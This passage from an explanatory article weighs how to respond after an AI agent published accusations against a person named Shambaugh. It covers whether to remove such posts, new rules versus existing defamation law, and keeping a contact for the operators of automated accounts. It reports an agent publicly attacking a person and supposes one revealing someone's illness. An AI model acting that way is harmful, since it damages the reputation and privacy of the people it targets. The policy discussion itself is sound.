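The target's wishes should count for a lot in deciding whether to remove an attack. Shambaugh had answered the accusations publicly and could tolerate leaving them up, but someone whose illness was revealed by an agent would have good reason to want every copy deleted.

### New rules or existing ones

Shambaugh has called for policies to identify AI agents, hold their operators liable and trace their owners, and for platforms to be required to enforce them. Others think existing rules are mostly enough. Dickinson argues that ordinary defamation law can deal with machine-written text, and GitHub's terms already make a human responsible for an automated account. On this view, a new law would mainly add paperwork for people who use agents responsibly.

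The two sides are closer on liability than they appear. Courts already have several ways to hold a careless operator responsible, and a statute restating this would have done little for Shambaugh. Finding the operator is much harder under existing law, at least in the United States, where this requires a lawsuit and the article can stay online in the meantime. Requiring hosts to keep a working contact for the person behind each automated account, and to forward complaints to that person promptly, would address this with a modest loss of privacy, though it would not stop someone determined to hide.
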